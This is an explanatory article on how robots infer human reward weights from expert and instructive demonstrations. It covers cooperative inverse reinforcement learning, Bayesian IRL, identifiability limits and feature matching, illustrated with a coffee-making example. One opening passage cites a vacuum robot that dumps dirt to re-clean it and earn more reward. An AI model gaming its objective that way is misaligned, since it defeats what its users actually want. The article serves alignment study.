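# How Expert and Instructive Demonstrations Inform a Robot's Inference of Reward Weights

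## Reward weights, demonstrations and the cooperative game

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from what she does. Roboticists use it because it is easy to make mistakes when writing her wishes down as a formula for the robot to maximise. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. A robot that learns by watching needs no such formula, but what it learns depends on how the person behaves while it watches.

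Someone making coffee for herself does it efficiently and without explanation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is a poor way to teach a watching robot to get coffee. If she wants the robot to take over the job, she might explain the steps, show it where the backup supplies are, and demonstrate what to do when a pot has been on the heating plate too long. She wants coffee without much trouble in both cases, but she behaves differently. This raises the questions of what a robot can infer about her wishes from each kind of behaviour, and which kind leaves it better able to help her.

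### Rewards, weights and beliefs

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s (such as the current state of the kitchen), actions a, a transition rule T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R that scores states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. The value of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

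In much of the theory, the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = φ(s)·θ. The feature function φ(s) lists the properties of a state that might matter to the person, and θ contains her reward weights.

Suppose three features matter in the kitchen: whether a cup of coffee arrives, how many minutes it takes, and how many spills somebody has to wipe up. A patient person might have the weights (20, −1, −4) and a hurried one (20, −3, −4). Of the two ways to make the coffee, the careful method takes four minutes and spills nothing, so its feature counts, the totals along the trajectory, are (1, 4, 0). The quick method takes two minutes and causes one spill, so its counts are (1, 2, 1). Without discounting, the patient person gets a reward of 16 from the careful method and 14 from the quick one, while the hurried person gets 8 and 10. Each picks the method with the higher reward for her, which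 reveals something about her weights but not everything. For example, neither person's choice would change if her weight of 20 were 30.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, show that under a linear reward the value of a policy is also θ multiplied by its expected feature counts. Two policies with the same expected counts are therefore worth the same to the human, whatever her weights are. The inference method called feature matching relies on this fact.

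The robot knows φ but not θ. What it has is a belief, a probability distribution over possible weights, which starts from some prior and changes by Bayes' rule as it watches:

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × the product, over the steps of τ, of π(a | s; θ)

The last factor is the probability that a person with weights θ would take action a in state s. The robot therefore cannot update without a model of how a person with given weights behaves, and the right model depends on the kind of demonstration. The same four minutes at the counter support different conclusions depending on whether she was simply making coffee or making it to teach the robot.

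Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour, whereas behaviour cloning copies the actions themselves. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly, learning from some of an expert's routes. A cloner might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at one the expert never visited. An IRL learner might find that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and could use this to plan a new route.

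### The cooperative game

IRL by itself doesn't specify what the robot should do with its estimate of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot one fixed objective, to earn reward for the human, and treat θ as a fact about her that helps it do so. The robot should not adopt her reward function as its own. It can learn by IRL from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" In the kitchen, the robot earns reward when a cup reaches her, but not for fetching one for itself.

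The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game puts this into a definition. Many later papers call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, and the following elements:

- S, the states of the world, which both players see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot. The two sets can differ.
- T, the probability of each next state given the current state and both players' actions.
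- Θ, the set of possible reward weights. The human sees the true θ, the robot does not, and θ stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, a single number that goes to both players.
- P₀, the distribution that supplies the first state and θ. Both players know it, and it gives the robot its prior.
- γ, the discount factor.

At each step, the human and the robot both see the state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward and see the other's action, and the world moves to its next state. The human's policy may depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far. The robot's policy may depend only on the history of states and actions, which doesn't include rewards, so the robot cannot infer θ from the rewards it receives.

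Later versions of the game change some of these details. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first, and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), θ can differ from round to round, and the robot sees the reward it has just received.

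The 2016 definition gives both players the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning is an explicit goal. A robot rewarded for the accuracy of its estimate would have a reason to keep testing the human's preferences long after it knew enough to do the task. The shared reward also distinguishes the game from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for an employee who has his own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in the game comes entirely from what the robot does not know.

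An earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, also has an assistant helping someone whose goal it cannot see, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits this model and CIRL as the origin of assistance games. But the hidden-goal model treats the human as part of the environment, so it cannot represent her incentive to teach.

In the game, θ is the only thing the human knows and the robot doesn't, so the game leaves out private knowledge about the world, such as where the spare beans are in the coffee story. It also makes the strong assumption that she knows θ. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, by a researcher who worked on a follow-up paper, calls this assumption "very weird", since people often can't tell whether they will like a food such as durian before trying it. The same researcher thinks assistance games never gained much traction,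 largely because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. Work on demonstrations has mostly kept the assumption that the human knows θ, and without it the idea of an expert who maximises her own reward would need rethinking.

Comparisons of demonstrations often use a two-phase form of the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship CIRL. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting, and the robot updates its belief about θ. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and gets no further evidence about θ, so it must rely on the belief it has. Under a linear reward, the expected value of any policy is its feature counts multiplied by the average of θ under that belief, so the robot plans as if that average were the true θ. A robot that considers the patient and the hurried coffee drinker equally likely works with the weights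 (20, −2, −4). Both methods then have an expected value of 12, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

The robot's regret is the reward it would have collected had it known the true θ, minus the reward it collects by acting on its estimate, with both amounts scored by the true θ. If the robot mistakes the patient person for the hurried one, it uses the quick method and collects 14 instead of 16, a regret of 2. If it overestimates her dislike of waiting, setting that weight at −1.5 instead of the true −1, it still picks the careful method, so its regret is zero despite the error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different quantity, "assistance regret", which compares the pair's total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have collected in hindsight. It therefore also counts losses from the human's own choices or from poor coordination.

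### Kinds of demonstration

An exact expert demonstration maximises the human's reward as if no robot were learning from it. In the two-phase game, the human takes the action that earns the most immediate reward on her turn and ignores its effect on the robot's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a person "solipsistic".

Real people make mistakes, so most inference methods assume a noisy expert, who takes better actions more often but not always:

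π(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

The rationality parameter β sets how closely she follows the best action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows towards infinity she becomes an exact expert. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, write the same rule with λ = 1/β, so a small λ corresponds to a large β. If choosing a coffee method counts as a single action, the two methods differ in reward by 2 for each person, so at β = 1 the patient person uses the careful method about 88 per cent of the time and the hurried one about 12 per cent. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the careful method would then be 88 per cent sure that it was watching the patient person. At β = 0.5 it would be 73 per cent sure. The noise represents only error, and she still isn't trying to tell the robot anything.

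A teacher can take the learner into account without changing the expert's behaviour. In Cakmak and Lopes's 2012 work, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it, a teacher picks the starting states that leave the learner least uncertain, and an expert carries out the reward-maximising trajectory from each one. In the kitchen, the person would call the robot in on a morning when patient and hurried people would do different things, and then make coffee as usual.

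In an instructive demonstration, the human chooses her behaviour partly for what the robot will infer from it. In an example from Ho and colleagues, someone cooking a chicken for dinner works efficiently and avoids contaminating the other food. When she is teaching a novice, she makes sure the novice sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat, because this signals that contact between raw meat and other ingredients is bad. Good teaching examples also rule out other interpretations. The numbers 2, 2, 2 are all even, but 2, 18, 202 convey "even numbers" much better to someone who has never met the idea.

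Definitions of an instructive demonstration differ. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the probability that a teacher shows a trajectory depends only on how strongly it leads the observer to infer the true reward function. The human in a CIRL game also counts the reward she gains or loses during the demonstration. She accepts some inefficiency to teach the robot, but only if what it learns leads to enough later reward to make up for the loss.

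An in-task action is one that the human takes while she and the robot are both working on her goal. For example, she reaches for the milk, and the robot sees this and fetches a cup. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues stress that such actions both earn reward directly and carry information about θ. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) contrasts them with apprenticeship, where human and robot take turns demonstrating and performing the task. The human can take an in-task action without considering the robot, as an expert might, or choose it to inform the robot, as a teacher would. In-task actions are distinctive because the robot is acting too, so a misunderstanding can spoil the job she is in the middle of.

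| Behaviour | Does anyone take the learner into account? | What she may choose | Is the robot acting too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact expert demonstration | No | Only the actions that are best for her reward | No |
| Noisy expert demonstration | No | Any action, with better ones more likely | No |
| Selected expert demonstration | Yes, in picking the situation | The starting state; what follows is expert behaviour | No |
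| Instructive demonstration | Yes, in picking the behaviour | Any trajectory, including one that earns less while she shows it | Not during the demonstration |
| In-task action | Sometimes | Any action open to her in the shared task | Yes |

A literal robot treats every human action as an expert demonstration, perhaps a noisy one, while a pragmatic robot treats actions as chosen to inform it. The literal reading is reasonable if the human really is an expert in the narrow sense. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's best response to such a human, meaning the policy that earns the most reward given the human's fixed policy, is to use IRL and then plan with the average θ. They also prove that in some games the human's best response to this robot is to stop behaving like an expert.

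### What counts as her own reward

The expert and the teacher both pursue only the human's reward, and their weights θ can be identical. They differ in whose actions they count. The expert counts only the reward from her own actions, as though the robot did not exist. The teacher in the cooperative game also counts the reward from what the robot will later do for her, so the robot's belief matters to her. Research on optimal teaching treats efficient learning as the goal itself, but in the game she teaches only as far as it increases her reward.

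Hadfield-Menell's (2021) thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a person using a coffee robot for the first time. She can tell it which drink to make today, or spend five minutes at an interface describing the kinds of coffee she likes. Her choice depends on how much she values the robot's future help. Suppose she has the patient person's weights, so the five minutes reduce her reward by 5. Suppose also that without the description the robot would use the wrong method every other morning, with a regret of 2 each time, or 1 a morning on average. If she ignores the robot's future help, she won't use the interface. If she counts that help with a discount factor of 0.9 per morning, avoiding the regret from tomorrow onwards is worth 9 to her, so she uses the interface. With a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth only 4, so she doesn't. She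 also won't use the interface if the robot already knows what she likes, because she would gain nothing from the five minutes.

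## What a robot can conclude from expert demonstrations

Under the demonstration-by-expert assumption, the human picks an action with the highest Q(s, a; θ) in every state, as if she were working alone. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives two conditions for this. First, the expert is trying to collect reward, not trying out actions to see what happens. Second, her policy stays fixed, so what she does in a state doesn't depend on what she did or saw earlier. A skilled barista who wipes the steam nozzle twice because the robot was facing the wrong way the first time breaks the second condition.

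Because the expert's policy is fixed, the robot can treat each action as separate evidence about the reward weights and multiply the probabilities together. How much it can conclude depends on whether it assumes the expert is exactly optimal or only usually right.

### Constraints from an exact expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Lecture slides by Oh go through the argument for rewards that depend only on the state. The expert collects the current state's reward whichever action she takes, so only the states that might come next can affect her choice. Her action is optimal if it leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The value V of each state depends in turn on the reward R and on T_π, the table of transition probabilities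 under her policy:

V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ R

Substituting this gives one condition for each alternative action a, whose transition table is T_a:

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The robot knows everything to the left of R, so each condition is a linear inequality in the reward. If R = φ(s)·θ, each condition is also linear in the weights θ.

In the kitchen example, let m be the penalty the expert assigns to a minute of waiting and p the penalty she assigns to a spill. The careful method takes two minutes longer and the quick one causes a spill, so an expert who picks the careful method must have p ≥ 2m. Suppose the machine is slow another morning, and the careful method takes seven minutes while the quick one still takes two. If she now picks the quick method, p ≤ 5m. The patient person (m = 1, p = 4) satisfies both inequalities, and the hurried person (m = 3, p = 4) fails the first. But anyone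 whose p is between two and five times her m would have made the same two choices.

Ng and Russell's first two algorithms need the expert's entire policy, while their third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. All three need some way to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. Slides by Martin describe one way to do this, which is to maximise the difference between the best action and the second best. This rule is convenient, but the demonstrations give no reason to believe it, since an expert may well be nearly indifferent between her two best options.

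### Updating on a noisy expert

With hard constraints, one mistake can mislead the robot permanently. If the patient person is half asleep one ordinary morning and uses the quick method, the robot infers that p ≤ 2m and rules out her true weights. Ramachandran and Amir avoid this by using the noisy-expert rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ) (they write α for β), and applying Bayes' rule.

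We can illustrate the update by adding a third candidate, a tidy person with weights (20, −1, −8), who minds a spill twice as much as the patient person does. The robot starts with equal belief in all three and assumes β = 1. It sees the careful method on two ordinary mornings and then the quick method on the slow morning.

| | Patient (20, −1, −4) | Hurried (20, −3, −4) | Tidy (20, −1, −8) |
|---|---|---|---|
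| Chance of the careful method, ordinary morning | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Chance of the quick method, slow morning | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Belief at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one careful choice | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| After two careful choices | 43% | 1% | 56% |
| After the quick choice on the slow morning | 90% | 2% | 8% |

Each row of beliefs follows from the one above it by Bayes' rule. After the first morning, the probability of the patient person is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12 + 0.998) = 0.44. The second careful choice barely separates the patient person from the tidy one, since both would nearly always make it, but one choice in a different situation separates them well. Hard constraints would have left only the patient person. The noisy model leaves 10 per cent of the probability on the other people, because one of the choices may have been a slip.

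Ramachandran and Amir treat the factor that normalises the probabilities as a constant in their formulas. But this factor must depend on θ, as it does in the table, for a policy's probabilities to add up to one in every state. A robot that ignored this dependence would favour weights that make every action look good.

The prior also matters, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest several. A uniform prior suits a robot that knows nothing about the task. A Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, suits tasks where most states have rewards near zero. They also prove that when the expert is optimal and the robot knows her whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so the algorithm's rule for picking one reward amounts to a prior belief about what rewards look like.

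The single most probable reward can be a poor summary of the robot's belief. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, the expert keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three states, and she could be trying to reach any of them. The mean of the belief gives some weight to all three, and the robot also plans with this mean once it acts alone.

Computing this mean exactly is hard, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. They tested the method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, where the demonstrator was either a learner stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy or a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies it produced lost less value. Neither demonstrator follows the exp(βQ) rule, so these results suggest that the method can work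 despite at least some departures from its model.

### What perfect data leave open

More demonstrations remove the uncertainty that comes from seeing too few choices, but some uncertainty remains. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe some ambiguity as fundamental, because several reward functions usually fit the same policy.

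Martin notes in the slides that an all-zero reward, R = 0, satisfies every one of Ng and Russell's inequalities. Under that reward, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The noisy model handles this case better. It predicts that a person with all-zero weights would choose at random, so a robot that watches someone make consistent choices soon assigns those weights little probability.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also leaves an exact expert's behaviour unchanged. For example, the weights (20, −1, −4) and (40, −2, −8) lead to the same coffee. For a noisy expert, doubling θ has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so a robot that doesn't know β can't distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weaker ones. The robot doesn't need to know the scale of the weights to choose between two ways of making her coffee, but it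 does need to know it to weigh her reward against something on another scale, such as another person's reward.

Reward shaping is harder to spot. It adds c(s), which can be any function of the state, to the reward in each state and subtracts γ times the expected c of the next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this does not change a noisy expert's behaviour. Suppose c is 5 when the kettle is full and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. When a person fills the kettle, shaping reduces her immediate reward by 4.5. One step later she gets an extra 5, which is worth 4.5 at the time she decides, so the two changes cancel and she has no reason to act differently.

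The same paper shows that if the transition rule and the discount factor stay the same, every reward in the shaped family gives the same difference in value between any two policies, so a robot can compare plans without knowing which reward is the true one. If either changes, the comparison can go wrong. For example, if the robot plans with γ = 0.5 using the shaped kettle reward, filling the kettle still carries a penalty of 4.5, but the later bonus is now worth only 2.5. The robot therefore calculates a net penalty of 2 that the human never experienced.

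The robot can fit the demonstrations just as well with an even odder reward, the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. A noisy expert with β = 1 and that reward behaves exactly as she does. This works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the person was an expert, because someone who was teaching or acting with little skill would also look like a noisy expert under some reward function.

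A robot can pick one reward from the family by fixing part of it in advance, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Economists often do this, and it works if somebody knows what doing nothing is worth. More varied demonstrations can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that, for noisy experts of this kind, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

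Expert demonstrations don't reveal the weights of features the expert never had to trade off. Both methods produce a cup of coffee, for example, so the robot can't learn how much she values the coffee by watching her choose between them, however many mornings it watches. It would need that weight to decide later whether to wake her for coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same limitation on a grid where some areas have higher rewards than others. The expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is but very little about the rest of the grid, including a second area of high reward that she never visited.

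### Acting on a reward that is only partly known

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the demonstrations would lead the robot to do the same thing. When the rewards would lead to different behavior, most methods treat whichever one the algorithm returns as the true reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that there is no clear reason to expect this to work well, and that the user gets no estimate of how badly it might fail.

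Lazzati and Metelli's alternative starts from the feasible set, which contains all the rewards that fit the evidence. For each option, the robot works out how much it would lose if the true reward were the least favourable one in the set. It then picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Lazzati and Metelli call that smallest loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. If this loss is too large, the robot should collect more evidence before acting, or its users must accept weaker guarantees.

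In the kitchen example, with m set to 1, p is between 2 and 5. On a new morning, the quick method would save three minutes and cause one spill. The robot can lose at most 1 by using the careful method (if p = 2) and at most 2 by using the quick method (if p = 5), so it should use the careful method. A robot that had settled on p = 2.5, which fits everything it has seen, would have used the quick method and risked the larger loss.

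Lazzati and Metelli also built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest values of this preference across all feasible rewards and returns their midpoint. With enough data, its error exceeds the uninformativeness by no more than a margin the user chooses, and the amount of data it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward strictly satisfies every constraint set by the evidence.

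In one illustration, a simulated person, Alice, valued a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, the feasible values for this preference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by about 1.64. The midpoint's actual error was 0.19. Because the range included zero, however, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

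Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because their learner has no probabilities over rewards. The robot in a cooperative game has a prior, but planning with the mean reward is only as good as that prior. If nobody has good grounds for the prior, the worst-case rule looks more sensible than it does in the textbook version of the game.

### A ceiling on what one action can show

A literal robot can also get stuck partway through a shared task, between two goals that call for different actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a game in which a human and a robot take turns adding blocks. The human wants one of two four-block shapes and doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces. Her first block fits both shapes, so the robot can't tell from it which one she wants. The robot then puts a block on top, which also fits both.

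Two blocks remain, one for her and one for the robot. The side shape needs both at the side, and the mixed shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose she puts her block at the side. An exact expert who wants the side shape has no other good move, so she does this with probability 1. An expert who wants the mixed shape could equally well start at the side or on top, since working alone she would place both blocks anyway. The usual convention is that an expert takes tied actions equally often, so she starts at the side with probability 1/2. If the robot's prior belief in the side shape is b, Bayes' rule gives

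b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot's belief rises from a prior of 0.2 to at most 1/3. This is the limit as β goes to infinity, so assuming a more rational human can't raise it further. With a noisier human, who makes the right move for the side shape 88 per cent of the time, the belief reaches only 0.31.

Besides leaving the robot with a cautious estimate, this inference can lead it to misplace the next block. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block costs 1. After her side placement, a robot with belief q in the side shape expects 2q from adding another block at the side and 2(1 − q) from putting one on top. It puts the block on top if q is below 1/2, which happens when the prior was below 1/3. If she wanted the side shape, the pair then gets 0 instead of 2.

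She also can't avoid the mixed shape by placing a block on top herself. The robot would then be sure she wanted that shape and would complete it with a block at the side. No move of hers corrects the robot, so she gets the mixed shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

The general result applies to any two goals where every optimal action for the first is also optimal for the second. If the first goal has k optimal actions and the second has m, seeing one of the shared actions multiplies the odds on the first goal by at most m/k. In the block game, that factor is 2. When both goals have the same optimal actions, the factor is 1, which is why the opening block was uninformative.

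The ceiling depends on how the model counts actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat placements that differ only by a rotation or a shift as the same action. If the robot counted left and right as two separate side placements, k would be 2 and m would be 3, and a prior of 0.2 would rise only to 0.27. The ceiling also applies to each action separately. If she could make the same choice in several fresh games, the odds under their count would double each time, and a robot that started at 0.2 would favour the side shape after three games, but a single game doesn't give her three chances. A pragmatic robot can exceed the ceiling by assuming she chose her move to inform it.

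### When nobody demonstrates the best behaviour

The noisy-expert model allows for slips but assumes the person has the right goal. Real demonstrators can also make systematic errors. One colleague may always overheat the milk, and another may not know about the second grinder.

Pooling their demonstrations doesn't fix this. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, consider maximum-entropy IRL, which finds a policy whose feature counts match those in the data. When several people contribute equal amounts of data, the policy matches their average feature counts, so it earns exactly their average reward if the reward is linear in those features.

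The IRLEED method gives each demonstrator i a bias εᵢ, so that she acts on θ + εᵢ instead of θ, and a precision βᵢ, which works like the rationality parameter. It estimates the shared θ together with everyone's bias and precision, and precise demonstrators have more influence on the estimate of θ.

The true θ is one of several values that fit the data best. IRLEED could fit the same data equally well by setting the shared θ to zero and attributing each person's behavior entirely to her own bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalizing large biases, but they don't guarantee that the method finds the true reward. Comparing people also can't reveal a bias they all share, for example if all the colleagues overrate speed by the same amount.

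The method often helps. In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, it improved on maximum-entropy IRL by an average of 30.3 per cent across 121 combinations of bias and precision. In a simulated moon-landing task with biased and imprecise demonstrators, it earned 1.28 times the return of the best demonstrator, while the earlier method it builds on earned 0.68 times. On two Atari games with a mix of expert simulations and human play, it beat the earlier method by 17 per cent. It did less well on a simulated hopping robot, where training on a mixture of good and bad demonstrations gave worse results than training on the good ones alone.

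Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward, but no model of how people err. The robot keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

This works only if no limit is so tight that it excludes a reward the robot is trying to recover, and Kim and colleagues assume that none is. Under that assumption, adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set, and it shrinks the set if enough of what she does is new and her limit is small enough. Their sufficient condition for shrinking the set is strict. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations of state and action, and the newcomer spends 20 per cent of her discounted time outside them, the condition requires her limit to be below 0.2/50 = 0.004,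 on a scale where the rewards of all combinations add up to 1.

Two further theorems bound how far the truly optimal policy can fall short of optimal under the remaining rewards. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal expert. If the mixture differs from the expert by 0.05 in how it divides its time, and its average limit is 0.02, then the truly optimal policy is at most 0.07 short of the best under every remaining reward.

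The other theorem requires only that the demonstrators together rule out every seriously wrong reward, so none of them has to be near-expert. Suppose that, under some acceptable reward, a demonstrator falls short of the optimal policy by almost as much as her limit allows. A wrong reward that widens that gap would push her past the limit, so the robot can reject it. Poor demonstrators are useful here because the robot knows fairly accurately how poor they are, and with a looser limit it could not reject the wrong reward.

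Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured the shortfall of the optimal policy under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their new method. With maximum-entropy IRL, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who mostly ignored the portals. When the demonstrators instead knew increasing numbers of portals, up to one who knew all 20, the shortfall reached 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum-entropy IRL.

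A similar pattern appeared when a small language model learned to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew one tool. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent of the time with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Even so, the old ambiguities remain. A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so it satisfies every limit. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy they believe to be much worse. This resembles Ng and Russell's rule, except that the baseline adds some outside knowledge.

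Choosing the limits is harder, because people rarely know how far short of the best they fall. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. A robot learning what somebody wants needs other evidence of her wishes to make that check, because the demonstrations alone can't show whether a limit has become so tight that it excludes her true reward.

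## Inferring reward weights by matching features

A robot that can't determine a person's reward weights may still be able to perform a task as well as she does. If its behaviour produces the same average feature values as hers, it earns the same average reward, whatever her weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built an algorithm on this idea in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, staying clear of the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although they could both drive, they didn't believe they could write down the weights for these features.

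### Why equal feature counts give equal value

If the reward is R(s) = φ(s)·θ, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)·θ] = θ·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = θ·μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step, so they factor out of the expectation and leave μ(π), the policy's expected feature counts, with later features discounted by γ. Abbeel and Ng call these the feature expectations. Two policies with the same μ have the same value under every θ, whereas policies that differ in even one count have different values when θ gives weight only to that feature. A robot with no information about θ must therefore match every count to guarantee that it does as well as the expert.

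A near match is nearly as good. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|θ·μ(π₁) − θ·μ(π₂)| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)‖

so if θ has length at most 1 and the two sets of counts are within ε of each other, the values are within ε too.

This argument concerns only averages. One spill every morning and two spills every other morning give the same expected count, but the second pattern varies more from morning to morning. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets the learner the stricter target of matching the whole distribution of the expert's total reward, and covers the case where that reward is an unknown weighting of known features.

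### The algorithm of Abbeel and Ng

This section uses one small example for all its methods. A person carries one of three trays to a table. Tray a holds two coffees, tray b a coffee and a tea, and tray c two teas. Each tray is one trajectory, and the features are the numbers of coffees and teas, so the feature counts are a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 2). Her true weights are (0.5, 0), meaning she likes coffee and doesn't care about tea, so the trays are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to her. She is a noisy expert with β = 1, and picks a, b and c about 51, 31 and 19 per cent of the time. Her expected feature counts are therefore about (1.32, 0.68), which don't match those of any single tray.

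Abbeel and Ng's robot knows the features and the transition rule, and has a planner that finds the best policy for any weights it is given. It estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the discounted counts over the trajectories it has seen. The expert needn't be optimal. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
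3. If t is no larger than the tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, in which the robot guesses a reward that would explain why the expert does better. A small margin means that no weights can separate the expert from the policies on the list, which happens only when some mixture of those policies has feature expectations within ε of hers. To follow a mixture, the robot picks one policy at random at the start and uses it for the whole task. Alternatively, a human can inspect the policies and choose an acceptable one. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version of step 2, the projection method, which sets the weights to μ_E minus the feature expectations of the best mixture so far.

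Suppose the robot starts with tray c, whose counts are (0, 2). The projection method gives weights proportional to (1.32, −1.32), and the best tray under those weights is a. Choosing tray a 66 per cent of the time and tray c 34 per cent of the time matches her average counts of (1.32, 0.68) exactly, so the algorithm stops. The robot now earns the same average reward as she does under her true weights, 0.66. But it never picks tray b, which she picks almost a third of the time, and the weights from step 2 imply that she dislikes tea as much as she likes coffee. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only the robot's performance, and acknowledge that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

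They prove that with k features, each between 0 and 1, the algorithm stops after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. They also prove that the robot's value will fall short of the expert's by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if it has seen

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. Both results assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. For 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second formula asks for about 19,000 demonstrations, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 10.

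In practice, the algorithm needed far fewer trajectories. Abbeel and Ng tested it on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried rewards. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The robot approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories. A robot that copied the expert's action in every state it had seen her visit, and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

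In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, a person inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style. Every chosen policy appeared to reproduce its style, though there was no true reward to score it against.

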